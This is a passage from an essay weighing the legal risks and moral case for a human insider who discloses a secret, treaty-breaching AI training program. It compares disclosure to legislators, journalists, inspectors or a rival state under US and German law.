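In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud in a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. That protection doesn't extend to an insider who gives a legislator documents.

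The two countries differ most when the recipient is a journalist. In the United States, the researcher would be committing the same offence as Reality Winner. In Germany, she might not be committing any state-secrets offence, although officials and others under a formal secrecy duty could still be charged with breaching it.

Her report to the inspectorate is the one the treaty is supposed to encourage, but its legal position is the least certain. The Espionage Act has no exception for treaty bodies. Because the draft would have the inspectorate forward everything to both governments, a prosecutor in either country could argue that she had knowingly used the inspectorate to reach a foreign power. An implementing law could prevent that argument by stating that inspectors are entitled to receive evidence of a breach and that telling them doesn't count as telling a foreign state.

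Sending the log straight to the rival is the easiest disclosure to punish. No law mentioned here would excuse it, and even Rotblat's proposal would have citizens report to an international authority rather than to another country. The insider might still choose the rival because it has the strongest reason to act, which would raise $p$.

Judges in Germany, Canada and the European court would all look more kindly on her if she had tried a domestic channel first. Unfortunately, doing so also tells more people who she is. Suppose that approaching a legislator raises her chance of identification, $q$, from 30% to 80%. Her expected penalty, $qP$, then falls only if going there first cuts the punishment by more than

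$$1-\frac{0.3}{0.8} = 62.5\%$$

An insider who reports a covert AI program to a legislator before telling a journalist takes an extra risk. A full legal defence to a later charge of telling the journalist would make that risk worth taking, but in the United States the earlier report gives her no such defence. She would be taking the risk mainly in the hope that the legislator stopped the program.

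### The moral case on each side

One argument for an insider staying silent is that elected leaders are responsible for national security and see intelligence that she doesn't. She also signed a secrecy agreement, and a state couldn't keep any secrets if each engineer decided which ones to keep. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar points out that leakers have no democratic mandate and often know only part of the story. The rival may also have broken the treaty first, and international law can let a country suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously violated.

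Her defenders can appeal to democracy too. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US senators who vote, and the public can see how they voted. A government that breaches the treaty through a secret program overrides that decision without telling voters. She made her secrecy agreement with the same state that made the treaty.

The rival's cheating is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. Under the usual rules, a government that wants to suspend a treaty because of another party's breach must notify the other parties. It can't keep filing false declarations. It might fear that an announcement would expose the spy who discovered the rival's program, but it could give notice without revealing everything it knew. If her manager is telling the truth, her country has a reason to leave the treaty openly, but it hasn't done so.

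Sagar accepts some leaks, but he would want clear evidence of an abuse of power, a disclosure no larger than necessary, and no disproportionate threat to public safety. The researcher could come close to meeting these conditions by revealing the run's size and date but not how the model works. Giving the rival the whole log would be harder to justify.

He also thinks that leakers should identify themselves so that others can judge their motives. Matthew Diaz came to a similar view about the valentine he sent anonymously, but he served six months, whereas the researcher could face life in prison. An inspector who met her in private could judge her motives without publishing her name.
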